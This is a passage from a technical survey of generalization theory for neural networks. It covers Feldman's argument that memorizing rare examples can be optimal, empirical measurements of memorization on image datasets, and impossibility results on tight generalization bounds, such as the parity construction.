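Bounds of other kinds have done better at this. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, list seven requirements for a good bound. The first is that it should rise and fall with the difficulty of the data, including when labels are corrupted. Their own PAC-Bayesian bound depends on the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the training labels before training. In over 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures and five image datasets, the bound was non-vacuous and followed the error as data, architecture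 and training set size changed. It does not capture differences between optimizers, which a stability analysis of SGD addresses.

### Memorizing rare examples can be optimal

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that the ability to memorize labels can be necessary for low population risk, so a better algorithm would not necessarily avoid fitting random labels. Image and text data have a long tail, meaning that many rare kinds of example together make up a large share of the data. If a photograph of an unusual bird from an unusual angle is the only one of its kind in the training set, the learner can classify similar photographs correctly only by memorizing its label.

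In the simplest version of his model there are N distinct points, each standing for one such kind. The learner does not know how frequent each point is, only a distribution from which the frequencies come. The labels contain no noise, and they reveal nothing about the frequencies. For every algorithm and every training set, Feldman's Theorem 2.3 gives

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + Σ_ℓ τ_ℓ · m_ℓ,

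where m_ℓ is the expected number of points that occur ℓ times in the training set and that the model gets wrong, and τ_ℓ is the expected frequency of a point, given that it occurred ℓ times. The proof is short. A model that gets a training point wrong will be wrong each time that point turns up again, which happens with probability τ_ℓ on average.

Feldman considers 50,000 points and n = 50,000 training examples, where the frequency of the i-th most common point is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training examples then occur only once, and τ₁ is 0.47/n. With ten equally likely classes and unpredictable labels, a learner that guesses on the points that occur once is wrong on 90% of them, which adds 0.47 × 0.17 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points, to its error. The lowest possible error is about 15%, because about 17% of new examples are points missing from the training set and 90% of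 guesses on them are wrong.

The learner cannot memorize only the useful examples. The rarest point has a frequency of 0.09/n, so memorizing its label improves accuracy very little, but a learner that has seen it only once cannot tell it from a more common point. The same reasoning applies to some wrong labels. If an example is the only one of its kind and its label is still the most likely one, the best learner memorizes that label even though it may be wrong. If the training set contains many similar examples with a different label, memorizing the odd one is unnecessary and can be harmful.

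Strong stability rules out this kind of memorization. Suppose an algorithm is ε-uniformly stable under the 0-1 loss in Feldman's example. If we replace a training point that occurs once with a different point, the algorithm has no information about the label at the old point and is wrong there with probability 0.9. By stability, it is still wrong there with probability at least 0.9 − ε when the old point is in the training set. By the theorem, its error exceeds the lowest possible error by at least 0.08(0.9 − ε). The table compares an algorithm that has ε = 0.01 with one that memorizes every label.

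| Algorithm | Training error | Error on new data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizes every label | 0% | 15% | 15 points |
| ε = 0.01 | at least 21% | at least 22% | at most 1 point |

The stable algorithm has a much better guarantee on its gap but produces a worse model. An algorithm needs an ε of at least about 0.77 to get within one point of the lowest possible error. Even the memorizing algorithm's on-average stability parameter cannot be small, because its gap is 15 points.

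Differential privacy, a strong form of stability, limits how much any one training example can change the probability of any outcome of training. Feldman points out that networks trained with it have a very small generalization gap but lower accuracy. In one comparison using the same models, private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on a dataset of house numbers.

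Feldman's theorem makes the strong assumption that the learner cannot predict well on a kind of example before it has seen one. For continuous data, he also assumes that a model that is right on one example of a kind tends to be right on others of that kind. Whether these assumptions hold depends on the data and the network, and they need testing.

### Measuring the influence of single examples

*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) tested the theory on real images. It defines the memorization of a training example as the rise in the probability that the network classifies the example correctly when it is added to the training set. Averaged over examples and datasets, memorization equals the expected generalization gap under the 0-1 loss.

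Measuring the effect of removing each example directly, by retraining without it, would take millions of runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and 2,000 for ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the data. For each example, they compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it, so every run provided information about every example.

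On ImageNet, about 32% of the training examples had a memorization of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random examples lowered it by 2.6. Memorized examples are thus somewhat more useful than average. Some images in CIFAR-100 and ImageNet had a memorization close to 1, and these were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. An estimate near 1 means that, for some training subset, removing the image changes the expected loss on it by almost the maximum, so ε is near 1 even when one considers only datasets with the original labels.

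The theory also predicts that many memorized training examples each improve accuracy on particular test examples. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of one training image and one test image from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points.

| Dataset | Pairs found | Test images in them | Of these, influenced by only one training image |
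|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 1,298 |

The 888 test images make up 8.9% of the CIFAR-100 test set. When Feldman and Zhang trained without the training images in these pairs, accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, and accuracy on the whole test set fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. The 888 images account for nearly all of the drop in overall accuracy, so removing the paired training images had little effect on the rest of the test set.

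Part of the effect is an artefact of data collection. The pairs with an influence above 0.4, fewer than 20% of the total, were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. Memorizing a near-duplicate raises test accuracy but does not show that the network learned anything about a rare kind of image.

Most of the memorization takes place in the lower layers. Feldman and Zhang trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything below the last layer and trained a new last layer on each of the random subsets. Only 38 examples had a memorization score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained the full network each time. On ImageNet, the certificates of Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker cover small classifiers on top of a frozen network, so they leave out the lower layers.

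*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first test of the theory on language tasks. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), that study's results also support the theory, but how far the theory extends to typical datasets remains unclear. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features.

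### When a tight bound can exist

Feldman's result concerns the error of a stable algorithm. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2024) prove in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that, without further assumptions, there is often no formula, based on stability or not, that reliably predicts the population risk of a network that fits its training data.

They call a class of models estimable to within η, at sample size n and confidence 1 − δ, if there is a function E of the learned model and the training set such that

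|E(A(S), S) − R(A(S))| < η

with probability at least 1 − δ. This must hold for every algorithm A that returns models from the class and for every data distribution on which some model in the class makes no errors. A bound that is tight in all these cases could itself serve as E, so if the class is not estimable, no such bound exists. They call a setting overparameterized if no algorithm can reliably reach a low risk from n examples across a given collection of distributions. The definition does not mention the number of parameters.

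Their Theorem 2 concerns classes of large VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the models in the class can label in every possible way. Suppose the data are drawn uniformly from d such inputs and the true labelling is chosen at random from all 2^d. If the sample size n is at most d/2, every estimator of the risk has an error of at least about (d − n)/(4d), which is 1/8 at n = d/2, with probability about 1/2 or more in at least one of two situations. In the first, the algorithm returns the true labelling whenever the sample is consistent with it. In the second, the algorithm is a random one that always fits its training data.

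The estimator receives a labelling and a sample that the labelling fits. If the labelling is the true one, its risk is 0. If it is a random labelling that fits the sample, it is wrong on about half of the inputs outside the sample, so its risk is at least about (d − n)/(2d). Each pair of labelling and sample is equally likely in both cases, so no single estimate can be within (d − n)/(4d) of both risks.

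Stability bounds can use more information than this because they depend on the algorithm. Gastpar and colleagues therefore also let the estimator depend on the algorithm, and prove a trade-off between learning and estimability. In an overparameterized setting, an algorithm that learns a suitable subset of the class well is not estimable. The subset must produce training sets that resemble those from the rest of the class.

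The main example is parities. Each input is a random string of d bits, and the label indicates whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of positions is odd. Two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs. Consider an algorithm that prefers parities of the first n bits and trains on n < d examples. With probability at least 0.29, exactly one parity of the first n bits fits the training labels, whatever they are, and the algorithm returns it. If the hidden subset lies within the first n positions, the risk is 0. If it also includes a later position, the risk is 1/2. The training set looks the same in both cases, so any estimate of the risk is off by at least 1/4 in one of them, which gives a failure probability of at least 0.14.

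Gastpar and colleagues prove this figure for all algorithms with a linear bias of this kind. For deterministic algorithms with n ≥ 6, the failure probability is at least 0.32. Some neural networks can represent parities, and specific architectures can learn a suitable subset of parities with SGD, so the result applies to at least some networks.

The parity algorithm is extremely unstable. When exactly one parity fits, changing one training label makes the algorithm return a different parity, which reverses the prediction on half of all inputs. A uniformly stable algorithm is always estimable, because on every distribution the root-mean-square gap between its training loss and its population risk is at most 4ε + M/√n. By the trade-off theorem, it therefore cannot learn such a subset.

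Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, examine this connection with stability. They require an estimate to be accurate only on average over a collection of distributions. Let F be a family of classifiers with labels ±1. An algorithm is F-interpolating if it returns a member of F whenever some member fits the training set. For every class whose VC dimension d is large enough, and for every n ≤ √d/10, there are a family F within the class and a collection of distributions, each labelled by a member of F, such that for every F-interpolating algorithm and every estimator E(S),

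P(|E(S) − R(A(S))| ≥ 1/4) ≥ 1/6.

The probability is over a random distribution from the collection and a random training set. The restriction on n is severe, since 50,000 examples require d to be at least 250 billion. Gastpar and colleagues leave open what happens when n grows faster than √d but more slowly than d. A second theorem applies to any F with about 2ⁿ members in which nearly every pair disagrees on about half of all inputs. Because there are only 2ⁿ ways to assign labels of ±1 to n examples, several members often fit the same sample.

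Their positive result is that a sufficiently loss-stable algorithm does have a tight bound on its collection of distributions. An algorithm is loss-stable here if removing several training examples at once changes the loss little. Such a bound could come from setting aside 5,000 of 50,000 examples, training on the rest, and measuring the error on the 5,000. The standard error of this measurement is at most about 0.007, and stability ensures that the model trained on all the data has nearly the same risk. The resulting bound is tight, but this procedure is close to using a validation set, which, as Gastpar and colleagues wrote in their earlier paper, provides little insight into why an algorithm generalizes.

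They also relate the existence of tight bounds to the conditional variance of the algorithm's loss. Given a training set, the estimate of the risk with the smallest mean squared error is the average risk over the distributions that could have produced that set. Its mean squared error is the variance of the risk across those distributions. In the parity example, where the risk is equally likely to be 0 or 1/2, the standard deviation is 1/4. They would like to find a single quantity that is both necessary and sufficient for a tight bound, but it is still unknown whether one exists.

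They acknowledge that it is debatable how much of this applies to practical networks. Real images and labels may be more constrained than their overparameterized settings assume, and one can check empirically whether a bound is tight for a particular trained network. In their view, anyone who proposes a bound for such networks should state either the data distributions on which it is tight or an assumption about the algorithm that prevents it from learning subsets like these parities.
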